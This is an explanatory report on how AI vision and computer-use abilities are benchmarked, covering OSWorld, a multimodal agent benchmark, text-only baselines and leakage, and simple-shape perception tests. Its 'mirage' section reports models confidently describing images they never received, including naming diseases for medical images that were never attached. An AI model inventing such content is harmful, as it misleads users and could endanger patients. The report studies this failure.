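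One task is to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored in the browser. When the model signals that it has finished, a script checks the browser's data to see whether those cookies are gone. The model may use the settings menu, a keyboard shortcut or any other route, but it gets no credit for just reporting that the job is done. Each task has its own check, which takes a lot of work to build. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the benchmark.

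A model has more chances to fail in a multi-step task than in a single question. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will finish a 15-step task only 46% of the time. Computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, usually in about two minutes each.

The best model at launch, GPT-4, completed 12.24% of the benchmark's 369 tasks without seeing the screen. It worked from the accessibility tree, a text description of buttons and fields, with their positions, that operating systems provide for screen readers. Models that had only screenshots completed less than 6%, partly because they often misjudged where to click. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the correct response is to say so. A program that declared every task impossible would have scored 8.1%, more than any model that worked from screenshots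 alone.

The result also showed that exam scores were weak predictors of this ability. Claude 3 Opus was competitive with GPT-4 with vision on common benchmarks, but when working from screenshots it completed 2.4% of the tasks, less than half of GPT-4's share.

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released computer use as a public beta for developers, with an improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could move the cursor, click and type. The model completed about 15% of OSWorld tasks from screenshots alone, and 22% when allowed more steps. Other systems from that autumn, such as *Agent S* (2024), combined screenshots with the accessibility tree, so their results are not a pure test of vision. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) extended the OSWorld design to Windows, the system that most office workers use.

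In September 2025, Anthropic reported a score of about 61% on OSWorld for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The students' lead had shrunk from 50 points to about 11 in less than a year.

### Finished work from drawings, schematics and scans

In most question-answering tests, someone has already picked out the image that contains the answer. At work, a person has to find the right drawing among several files, decide which part to examine closely and turn the result into a document that others can use. Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA) tests this whole process in agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, with tools and without human help.

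*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 private tasks in ten sectors, from construction to healthcare. Professionals with at least five years of experience wrote them, and each took 3 to 8 hours to prepare and solve. A task comes with seven files on average, and 88% require a finished file, such as a report or a slide deck. Google has also published ten sample tasks. In one, an agent receives nine files and has to recognize Nottingham from an unlabeled map, combine building outlines with height and sunlight data, and write a report ranking the five best council buildings for solar panels.

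Each task has about 70 yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 5. The score for a task is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If a task had three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, an agent that met only the first and last would score 7/10, or 70%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* that Google announced a weighting of 75% for factual accuracy and 25% for visual design.

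Many criteria, such as the correct file format, are easy and would raise every model's score. Google therefore ran four earlier models three times on each task. A criterion counts as "Regression" if each of them met it in at least two runs, and as "Climb" otherwise. The main score uses only the 7,888 Climb criteria. Google uses the other 6,396 to check that new models have not lost old skills. All four models in Google's comparison met more than 95% of these.

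| Model | Climb criteria | All criteria | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% | 73.3% | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% | 71.9% | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% | 71.0% | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% | 69.3% | $6.03 |

The top three are statistically tied on the Climb criteria. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 points behind to 5.5 points ahead. Each model ran only once per task, and this interval leaves out the variation between runs.

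Claude Fable 5.2's score of 57% reflects partial credit across the tasks, not the share of tasks it finished. Singh and colleagues do not report how many deliverables met every criterion, because with 70 criteria a single slip or grading error would fail the whole task. But a customer may apply that standard. An engineer, for example, can't use a neat, mostly correct review of a machine part if it misses the one hole that is too close to the edge.

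OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna acts as the judge. It opens the finished files, looks at the pages and inspects details such as spreadsheet formulas. On 50 tasks it agreed with human experts on 96.2% of the criteria, while the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. It was more often too lenient than too strict, passing 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed and failing 2.1% of those they had passed. If the same rates held for the Climb criteria, a measured score of 56.6% would correspond to a true score of about 54.5%. This difference has little effect on the ranking as long as the judge is equally lenient with every model.

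Google also tested how much the tasks depend on sight by removing the tool that lets Gemini 4 Carbon view images. On GDPval, an earlier benchmark of office work, the model scored 88.1% with the tool and 88.2% without it. On MKA, its Climb score fell by 5.9 points without the tool, and the model took 28% more turns. It used code in place of the tool, for example to convert pictures into patterns of typed characters.

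Converting images into typed patterns worked fairly well on clean technical drawings and badly on photographs. In one task, the agent had to find road damage that an inspector had photographed but left out of the written log. With the image tool, it identified a pothole in every run and met 86.7% of the Climb criteria. Without the tool, its score fell to 14.3% because the pothole appeared in the typed pattern as a dark cluster, which the agent never recognized. Averaged over all tasks, however, Gemini 4 Carbon kept roughly nine-tenths of its Climb score without viewing any images. A high MKA score therefore reflects skill with code, documents and text extraction at least as much as the ability to interpret images.

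The benchmark can reveal failures that question answering would miss, such as a model never opening the decisive photograph, or reading a chart correctly and then putting the wrong number in a table. It is less useful for finding the cause, because an error in the final ranking of buildings could come from misreading the map, joining the data incorrectly or misunderstanding a rule. Google recorded which criteria depend on earlier ones, which could help trace an error to its source, but the benchmark scores each criterion separately. Narrower tests, such as Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), remain useful for diagnosis. *VIALS-AA* has 161 tasks on scientific images, and the top score at its launch was 64%.

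### A developer that ranks its own models

Google oversaw the writing of the tasks, chose which models to compare and decided which results to emphasize. Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the ranked models, helped design the benchmark and analyze the results, according to the paper's acknowledgments. None of this shows that Google favored its own model, but a developer can do so unintentionally, for instance by collecting the kinds of tasks its engineers have worked hardest on.

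Google took several precautions. The judge comes from a competitor, and Artificial Analysis maintains the open-source harness, Stirrup, and runs the public leaderboard. Anthropic's first place also counts against crude favoritism. Singh and colleagues add that an OpenAI judge shows no sign of favoring OpenAI, because GPT-6 Astra came last. This is weak evidence, since GPT-6 Astra might have scored even lower with a different judge.

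Two of the four models on the panel that separated Regression from Climb criteria were Gemini models, which could help or hurt Google. It could hurt because a criterion becomes a Climb criterion if even one panel model fails it. Weaknesses specific to Gemini therefore enter the main score, and Gemini 4 Carbon may have inherited some of them. Either way, the four models finish in the same order when all criteria are counted.

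Google's access to the tasks is harder to resolve. Keeping the tasks private prevents other developers from training on them, but Google has had them from the start. It can study its models' failures on all 200 before the next release, while Anthropic and OpenAI have only ten public samples. Even if no task entered Google's training data, that access could improve Gemini models' results on MKA more than on similar work. An outside group could check by writing new tasks in the same style and comparing models' results on the two sets.

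The choice of competitors also affected how Gemini 4 Carbon compared on cost. Google's announcement, *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026), presented the model as second in quality at a sixth of the leader's cost but, as Rijo noted, did not name the leader. Gemini 4 Carbon was the cheapest per task of the four models in Google's paper. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) covers more models and has the same top three. In that benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol scores within ten points of the leader and costs $1.11 per task, compared with $6.29 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

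Artificial Analysis also names a leader for each sector, with Gemini 4 Carbon first in healthcare and Claude Opus 5.5 first in construction. Each sector has only 20 tasks. Claude Fable 5.2's margin of error is 3.6 points on all 200 tasks and would be roughly 11 points on 20 tasks, so a hospital should not choose a model because of a narrow lead in healthcare. The low scores are more trustworthy than the ranking, because a developer has little reason to make its own model look worse than it is. But a developer may have some reason to prefer a hard test, since a low first score leaves room for its next model to improve.

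## How much of an image benchmark can be answered without the image?

Without the images, models still answer about half of the questions correctly on some widely used image benchmarks, but almost none on others. A model's score on the same questions without the images, called the text-only baseline, shows how much a benchmark depends on them. If a model scores 70% with the images and 45% without them, the images raised its score by 25 points, and the other 45 points are not evidence that it can interpret images.

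*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to 2017, when Goyal and colleagues showed that models could answer questions about pictures correctly from the question text alone. The multimodal models of 2024 made the problem worse, because most of them contained a language model that had already learned a great deal about history, biology and exam questions.

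### Unnecessary images and leaked answers

In March 2024, Chen, Li and colleagues tested language models and multimodal models on six image benchmarks (*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*). Google's Gemini Pro language model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a college-level exam benchmark, without the images. The vision version scored 44.4% with them. Random guessing would have scored 22.1%.

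They give two reasons for such results. The first is that many items can be answered without their image. Anyone who knows American geography can answer "What is the capital of Nebraska?" without a map. Asking for the capital of the highlighted state would have made the map necessary. Another item asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle", which gives away the answer. In ScienceQA, a set of science questions, 57% of the items were answered correctly by at least six of eight large language models without the images. The figure for AI2D, a test on scientific diagrams, was 46%.

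The second reason is contamination, which probably explains why models answered some items that do need their image. The leak can happen when a developer trains the language model, or later, when the developer trains it further on images and text together. Chen and colleagues proposed two measures to separate the benefit of the images from leaks in the later stage:

multimodal gain = score with images − score without images

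multimodal leakage = score without images − score of the original language model, or zero if this is negative

Sphinx-X-MoE, an open model built on the language model Mixtral-8x7B, scored 44.8% on MMMU with the images and 43.6% without them, while Mixtral alone scored 25.7%. The gain from seeing the images is 44.8 − 43.6 = 1.2 points. The leakage, which is the model's improvement over Mixtral without the images, is 43.6 − 25.7 = 17.9 points. Multimodal training raised the score by 19.1 points in total, and nearly all of that increase remained without the images.

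The 17.9 points may not all come from memorized answers. Language models often refuse to answer a question about a missing picture, and a refusal counts as wrong. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 10.1% on one of the six benchmarks, where guessing would have earned 24.3%. Chen and colleagues also ran the language models with two solved examples before each question, which reduced refusals. Mixtral's MMMU score rose to 35.1%, and using that score would cut Sphinx-X-MoE's leakage from 17.9 points to 8.5. Multimodal training may also teach a model to attempt every question, which could raise its score even if it hasn't memorized the answers.

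Refusals can also inflate the multimodal gain. On the benchmark that Chen and colleagues later built, GPT-4 with vision scored 57.1% with images, a gain of 43.6 points. Its score without images was therefore 13.5%, well below the chance level of 24.6%. If it had guessed instead of refusing, its gain would have been about 32 points.

The MMStar benchmark consists of items meant to be impossible to answer without the image. No more than two of eight language models could answer 11,607 of the 22,401 items in six existing benchmarks. Three experts reviewed those 11,607 items, and the final selection had 1,500. The best of 22 language models scored 26.4% on the final set, close to chance.

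A filter of this kind also removes good items. If eight models guess independently among four options, there is about a 32% chance that three or more will be correct, even on an item that no one could solve without the image. This did little harm to MMStar because there were plenty of items to choose from.

### How MMMU-Pro rebuilt MMMU

In September 2024, a team that included several of MMMU's creators published a harder version of the benchmark. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two questions that the language model Llama 3 had answered without the images. One shows a political cartoon and asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, an American farmers' organization. Llama 3 recalled what the Grange was and chose "Western farmers". The other asks for the labels of five stages in a figure of a virus infecting a bacterium. Llama 3 responded that it couldn't see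 the figure and chose the option that listed the stages in their usual order.

The team rebuilt the benchmark in three steps. First, four open language models tried each question ten times without the image. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times, and the team dropped every question that at least three of the four could answer. Because each model made ten attempts, lucky guesses barely affected this filter. The team then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 for each subject.

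Second, they raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and human reviewers checked the results in two rounds. The reviewers also discarded 70 questions with no clear connection to their image, which left 1,730.

Third, annotators displayed each question on a screen, with varying fonts and backgrounds, and took a screenshot or photo of it. The model receives only this image and has to read the question from it. The MMMU-Pro score is the average of a model's scores on the ten-option version and the screenshot version.

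Every model scored lower than it did on MMMU, with drops ranging from 16.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 26.9 points for the open model VILA-1.5-40B. The results for GPT-4o show where it lost points. The last column applies the usual correction for guessing to the published scores.

| Version | Chance level | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 22.1% | 69.1% | 60.3% |
| Filtered, usually four options | 24.9% | 64.7% | 53.0% |
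| Filtered, usually ten options | 12.8% | 54.0% | 47.2% |
| Filtered, question inside the image | 12.4% | 49.7% | 42.6% |

The extra options seem to have had the largest effect, lowering the score by 10.7 points. Correcting for guessing reduces that fall to 5.8 points, so nearly half of it came from fewer lucky guesses. The filter lowered the corrected score by 7.3 points, but that figure isn't a pure measure of answers given without the image, since questions that four language models can answer are probably easier than average in other ways too.

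The screenshots instead test whether a model can read a question and interpret a figure in the same picture. VILA-1.5-40B fell from 35.9% to 14.1%, close to chance, when the same questions were shown as screenshots. A low MMMU-Pro score can therefore mean that a model has trouble reading text in images.

### MMGist's audit of 18 benchmarks

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, including MMMU, MMMU-Pro, MathVista and AI2D. Five small models from different companies answered every item eight times without the image. On average, they answered 51.2% of MMMU correctly and 66.7% of AI2D, which tests diagram reading. Correcting for guessing, with the chance levels Chen and colleagues reported for these benchmarks, lowers the figures to about 37% and 56%.

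The audit then removed items in three stages.

| Stage | Items removed | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | — | 23,250 |
| Models can answer without the image | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Nearly all models answer correctly with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| The item itself is faulty | 1,569 | 7,262 |

The first stage removed items on which the five models' average accuracy without the image was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. This eliminated 40.7% of the pool.

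The second stage tested for saturation. Twelve models answered each item eight times with the image, and an item counted as saturated if their average accuracy was above 90%. Of the original 23,250 items, 49.7%, or roughly 11,600, were saturated. The first stage had already removed about 6,600 of these because models could answer them without the image, which left 4,954. About 70% of all the items removed in the first stage were also too easy to separate current models.

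The third stage screened for items that were hard because of a fault, such as an incorrect answer key, an ambiguous question or a scoring program that rejects equivalent answers. Automatic rules flagged 5,477 items, including those that all twelve models had failed. Five models judged each flagged item in two rounds, and people reviewed the items that the models labelled faulty.

MMGist consists of the 7,262 items that remained, or 31.2% of the original pool. MMMU kept 15.7% of its items, while ZeroBench, a deliberately difficult visual test, kept 96%. The results also depend on the models used, and a stronger language model may well answer more of the remaining items without the image. Yuan and colleagues expect some of these items to saturate as models improve.

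### Descriptions of images that no one sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models, when asked about a missing image, often described one instead of asking for it. The paper defines a mirage as a confident description of an image the model never received.

To measure how often models answer as if they had seen an image, researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without images. Gemini 3 Pro answered the license plate question with a Texas plate, BYR 3342. Asked to estimate the size of a crowd, it said there were exactly 98 people. Asked about a tissue sample, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit its answer.

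GPT-5 read all the replies and flagged those that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Unflagged replies counted as mirages, and on average they made up more than 60% of the total. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to rely on the visual evidence. The count may be somewhat too high, because it would also include confident replies that describe nothing. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' chat apps than through their APIs.

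In medicine, such an error could do harm. For example, a patient whose photo failed to upload could be told they have skin cancer. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, with a prompt that falsely said an image was attached. It often reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but it more often named a disease, such as melanoma or a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

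The same behavior affects benchmarks. Four leading models took six image and video benchmarks with and without the visual input. For each pair of model and benchmark, Asadi and colleagues calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The models averaged between 70% and 80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests at the upper end.

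The wording of the prompt also affected scores. On all three benchmarks in this comparison, GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. A text-only baseline in which the model is told that the image is missing may therefore underestimate how much it can get from the text. In another test, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about the benchmark's questions in training.

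The most extreme result came from a small language model with 3 billion parameters and no image input. Researchers trained it on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs from ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat the leading multimodal models and scored over 10 points higher than radiologists on average. The comparison with radiologists favors the model, because it had trained on questions from the same source and they had not. But a program that receives no X-rays should not be able to outscore radiologists on a test of reading them, so the questions and options must contain patterns that reveal many of the answers.

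Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that removing such patterns may not be enough, because a model can answer without an image in two ways. It can use clues in the text, or form an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answer from that. Better-written questions would help only with the first.

Ben-Levi and colleagues' evidence comes from the internal activity of two open models while an image was present. They trained simple classifiers on this activity to distinguish two groups of replies. The first group closely matched the model's replies to the same questions without the image. The second group answered questions for which the model, without the image, had responded that it needed one. For one of the models, the best classifier was right 97% of the time on radiology questions and 71% on a broader medical exam. The researchers interpret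 such differences between benchmarks as a sign of two mechanisms. This evidence is indirect, because a model can make careful use of an image and still give the answer it would have given without it. They leave a causal test to future work.

### How much of the mirage score is luck?

The mirage score doesn't correct for guessing. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions without the images scores 50%. If it scores 75% with the images, its mirage score is 50/75, or 67%, even though it learned nothing from the text. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of 430 yes-or-no questions.

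The correction for guessing fixes this. Subtracting the chance level from both scores gives

corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

In the yes-or-no example, the formula correctly gives (50 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 0. Asadi and colleagues ran the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, where chance is 25%, and published enough figures to apply the formula. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of the 1,730 questions correctly without images, or 47.9%, and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is 47.9/76.0, or 63%, while the corrected ratio is 22.9/51.0, or 45%.

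| Model on MMMU-Pro | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The correction also weakens one of the paper's main claims. Asadi and colleagues report that, for every pair of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the additional accuracy from the images. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, the figures are 47.9 and 28.1 points. But random guessing would score 25 points, and subtracting those leaves 22.9, which is less than the images added. After the same correction, the claim also fails for Gemini 3 Pro (19.6 points without images, 36.4 added by them) and holds only for Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6 and 18.4).

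Even so, corrected ratios between 35% and 57% are high for a benchmark already filtered to remove questions that language models could answer. The filtering used the open models of mid-2024, and the leading models of 2025 had more knowledge and reasoned better. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options, GPT-5.1's ratio falls from 71% to 57% after the correction, so most of its above-chance accuracy there was also possible without the images.

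Neither version of the ratio shows how a model reaches its answer when it has the image. A model that can answer without the image may still use it, just as a biology student who knows the stages of a viral infection by heart may still check the figure. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

### Why rankings survive when scores do not

If so many items don't require sight, one might expect the filtered benchmarks to rank models very differently. MMGist did not. Yuan and colleagues compared the order of 27 models on the full pool and on the filtered items using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With n models and no ties,

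ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank changes) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared rank changes add up to 50, so ρ = 1 − 300 / 19,656, or about 0.98. The top three models stayed in place, and only two of the 27 moved by more than two positions.

The unfiltered benchmarks are therefore good enough for a buyer choosing between a leading model and a small open one. They are less useful for comparing models with similar scores. The models ranked fifth to eighth on the full pool scored between 69.6% and 70.0%. On the filtered items, they scored between 49.8% and 54.1%, and GPT-5 dropped from fifth place to eighth. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 18th to 22nd, with its score falling from 58.3% to 30.3%.

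The high correlation doesn't prove that the full pool measures vision. The 27 models range from very small ones to the best available in early 2026, and the stronger ones tend to have more knowledge, better reasoning and better vision. A text-only test might therefore rank them in nearly the same order. The filtered items are also part of the full pool, which makes some agreement inevitable. A useful check would be to rank the models by their scores without images. If that ranking matched the one from the filtered items just as closely, the correlation would be no evidence about vision.

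Filtering casts more doubt on claims about absolute ability. The average score fell by 20.3 points after filtering, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to shortcuts and saturated items in the full pool. Part of this drop was unavoidable. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 items correctly, and a filter removes 30 items that every model gets right. The model's score falls to 45 out of 70, or 64%, even if all 100 items required careful looking. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.3% on the full pool and 65.2% on the filtered one, but neither score measures the share of visual problems it can solve.

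Comparisons between models and people require the same caution. Yue and colleagues estimated the human scores for MMMU-Pro, between 73% and 85%, from the original MMMU results, without having people take the new test.

Asadi and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion about rankings. When they removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, the order of the models changed on two of three benchmarks. Lucky guesses affect this filter much more than the one used for MMMU-Pro, because each model answered only once. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). The filter removed 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, so many of those may have needed the image after all.

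The changes in order were also small. On the remaining 428 MMMU-Pro questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1%, a difference of about five questions. More notably, GPT-5.1 had led by 8 points on the full set. That lead seems to have come mostly from questions that at least one of the three models could answer without the image or guessed correctly.

### Benchmarks that do need their images

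Some image benchmarks are much harder to answer without the image. MMBench, one of the six tests in the 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, asks about ordinary pictures. GPT-4 with vision scored 69.6% on it with the images and 17.6% without them, while its score on MMMU fell only from 53.6% to 45.1%. A language model may already have the knowledge tested by MMMU's college exam questions, but it can't get the contents of a particular photo from its training text.

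*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduces 2,366 questions about Polish culture and language, each tied to an image. Removing the images lowered the strongest models' scores by 32 to 48 percentage points. The best model, a version of Qwen3.5, fell from 71.5% to 31.8%, and much of its remaining score was luck. Without the images, it scored 54.2% on yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%, and its score on open questions fell from 64.5% to 12.1%.

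The benchmark's design explains much of this. While writing the questions, the team tested them on models without the images and rewrote or removed those the models could answer. Nearly 30% of the images came from the annotators' private collections, so they were unlikely to be in any training data. For multiple-choice questions, the team rotated the options and gave credit only if the model chose correctly in every rotation. With four options, random guessing earns credit (1/4)⁴ of the time, or about 0.4%.

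Even this benchmark had a shortcut, though a different one. When Kołos and colleagues kept the image and the options but removed the question, the leading models still answered 40% to 56% of the multiple-choice items correctly. Often only one option fits the picture, so a model can choose it without knowing the question. A text-only baseline cannot detect this shortcut because it removes the image.

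Singla and colleagues found an even sharper drop on questions from 21 public benchmarks. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. The benchmarks include AI2D, on which the models in the MMGist audit scored 66.7% without images. Scores as low as 5% suggest that the models had no options to choose from or declined to answer. The six models were fairly small, and a leading model might have answered more questions from the text alone.

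*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) falls in between. It is a Vietnamese benchmark of 2,548 questions with figures, taken from school exams, driving tests and IQ tests. Without the figures, the average accuracy of five commercial models dropped by 21 points to 51.5%, about twice the chance level, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 64%.

Dang and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' explanations. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations mostly relied on ruling out implausible options or on knowledge of the subject. They cited memory of 253 questions, but the researchers could match only 56 of these to the original exams, and removing the 56 barely changed any model's score. The researchers concluded that contamination was not the cause. Some contamination may have gone unnoticed, because the check would miss a memorized answer if the explanation didn't mention memory.

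Dang and colleagues also used the results without images to study errors. In 42% of the cases where a model was wrong with the figure, it had given the same wrong answer without it. They read this as a sign that models rely on their priors and ignore the figure. Coincidence could account for much of it, since two random wrong answers to a four-option question match a third of the time.

### Images with the important part missing

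A benchmark can require the image and still not require careful looking. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on three image benchmarks, including POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in a picture. Without the image, accuracy fell to nearly chance level on all three. But when the researchers covered much of the image in black or mixed it with random noise, most models stayed well above chance. In a separate test on POPE, two of the models lost only about 3% when three quarters of the image tokens were deleted at random.

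Another test blacked out only the object in question. One version of Qwen3-VL had correctly said "yes" for 96% of the objects in the original POPE images, and it still said "yes" for 90% after they were blacked out. The object's outline was still visible, however, and a person who saw a black shape like a glove on a baseball player's hand might also say "yes". When a black rectangle hid the outline as well, the rate fell to 74%.

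In the strictest version, an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated, so the correct answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Some of the edited pictures may have contained a second object of the same kind, but more likely the models relied on the rest of the scene, such as a baseball field when the question was about a glove.

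## Can models with high image scores see simple things?

In 2024 the leading models often could not see simple things. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91% on ChartQA, but when researchers drew two bent lines and asked how many times they crossed, it gave the right number for only 75% of the images. Newer models do better, but in January 2026 the best one tested still answered only about half the questions in a set of children's visual puzzles correctly, compared with 94% for adults.

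### Crossing lines, touching circles and nested squares

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on BlindTest, a set of seven tasks made of simple shapes on a blank background. The researchers drew the images from scratch, so no model could have memorized the answers, and the questions gave no clue to the answers. Each question came in two wordings. The scores below are from a revised version of the paper. The two rows on overlapping shapes belong to one task.

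| Task | Chance level | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count crossings of two lines (0–2) | 33% | 42% | 67% | 43% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 76% | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 74% | 83% | 72% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles (5–9) | 20% | 41% | 20% | 30% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons (5–9) | 20% | 20% | 24% | 2% | 78% |
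| Count nested squares (2–5) | 25% | 56% | 87% | 65% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 40% | 39% | 36% | 74% |
| Count colored paths between two stations (1–3) | 33% | 53% | 53% | 31% | 58% |
| Average | 24% | 50% | 58% | 46% | 78% |

The four models averaged 58%, or about 45% after the correction for guessing. GPT-4o did worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro here, although it had scored higher on seven well-known image benchmarks.

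The human score of 100% is an expectation, not a measurement. It is reasonable for counting four squares but less certain for the hardest pairs of circles, which were less than three pixels apart.

### Photographs that a caption can't replace

Three months earlier, *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar weakness with photographs, and it did measure human performance. The benchmark turns 14 classic computer vision problems into 3,807 multiple-choice questions, most of which people can answer within seconds. In the relative depth task, two points are marked in a photo and the model has to pick the one closer to the camera. In the visual correspondence task, a point is marked in one photo and the model has to find the same point in a second photo, taken from another angle or in different light.

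People scored 95.7% on average, GPT-4 with vision 51.3%, Gemini Pro 45.7% and Claude 3 Opus 44.1%. Chance was 38.1%, so GPT-4's score after correcting for guessing is 21%. Its results varied widely between tasks. It correctly chose the more similar of two pictures 83% of the time, but chose the better-fitting of two boxes for an object only 50.4% of the time. Each task has 117 to 172 questions, and on six of the 14 tasks GPT-4's score was within the range that guessing would usually produce.

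Fu and colleagues also tested how well a caption could replace the image in each benchmark. GPT-4 with vision wrote a detailed description of every image, including the position of any markers, and a text-only GPT-4 answered from the description. On MMBench, the text-only model scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-4 with vision did from the image. On MMMU it scored 47.2%, which was 9.6 points lower, and on BLINK it did no better than chance.

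This helps explain how a model could do well on exam questions and badly on circles. Many exam questions need only what a good caption contains, such as the species of a bird or the type of a chart. But the experiment can't show that BLINK's images are impossible to describe, because GPT-4 wrote the captions and could include only details it had detected. Careful human descriptions might have been more useful.

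### Why the models failed

The image encoder is one possible cause. Two common encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, were trained to match images with their captions. The caption "two blue circles" fits a picture whether or not the circles touch, so this training does little to make an encoder preserve that detail. In most models the encoder also processes the image without the question, so it can't focus on the parts of the image needed to answer it.

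Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues checked whether the encoders had lost the information. They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the encoder output of two small open models, LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5-vision. The probes were correct more than 99% of the time on both the crossing lines and the two circles. The full models scored 33% and 38% on the lines, where chance is 33%, and 73% and 84% on the circles. The information had reached the language models, which failed to turn it into correct answers.

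The probes had an advantage, since they had trained on thousands of these images and the models had not. The experiment also covers only two tasks. But a second result supports the same conclusion. The smallest and largest versions of LLaVA-OneVision use identical encoders, and the one with the larger language model was much better at naming circled letters.

Low resolution explains at most part of the models' errors on BlindTest. It makes small print illegible, but accuracy on the test mostly stayed about the same when the images were two or three times as wide. GPT-4o could read ordinary eye charts but misjudged some pairs of circles that were a full radius apart, a gap of at least 27 pixels.

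Adding space between the shapes helped far more than enlarging the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the circled letter 95% of the time when three blank spaces separated neighboring letters. Its counting accuracy rose from 66% to 100% when the researchers moved overlapping circles apart. In the version published in December 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues blamed the conversion of images into tokens for the models' errors. The probes worked just as well after the conversion, which is evidence against that explanation, at least for the two small models.

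Models also relied on what pictures usually show. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five overlapping circles, it answered "5" in 99.74% of cases, presumably because the Olympic logo has five rings. The test had equal numbers of images with five, six, seven, eight and nine circles, so a program that always answered "5" would have scored 20%, and Gemini scored 20.25%. Moving the circles apart did not solve the problem.

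A milder example is counting the rows and columns of a grid. GPT-4o did this correctly for 26% of empty grids and 53% of grids with a word in every cell, as in an ordinary table. In later experiments, researchers altered familiar things, for example by changing the number of stripes in a well-known logo. When they removed the background, which hints at what the object normally looks like, accuracy nearly doubled, rising by 21 percentage points.

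### Were the tests fair?

Willison (2024), in *10th July 2024*, objected to the title and framing of the BlindTest paper, which compared the models' vision to that of a nearsighted person or a blind person making educated guesses. The title does go too far, because a blind model would have scored about 24%, and these models could read whole words and count separate shapes. The paper measured a narrower weakness with shapes that are crowded, overlapping or nested.

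The researchers started with maps and graphs, which helps answer another objection, that nobody needs an AI model to count pentagons. Nguyen, one of them, says in TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests* (2024) that they noticed poor results on these images, then simplified them as far as they could while the models still failed. The published paper also gives practical examples, such as whether two streets intersect on a map of Manhattan or whether a stock price crosses a threshold. BLINK is a stronger reply because it consists mostly of real photographs and paintings.

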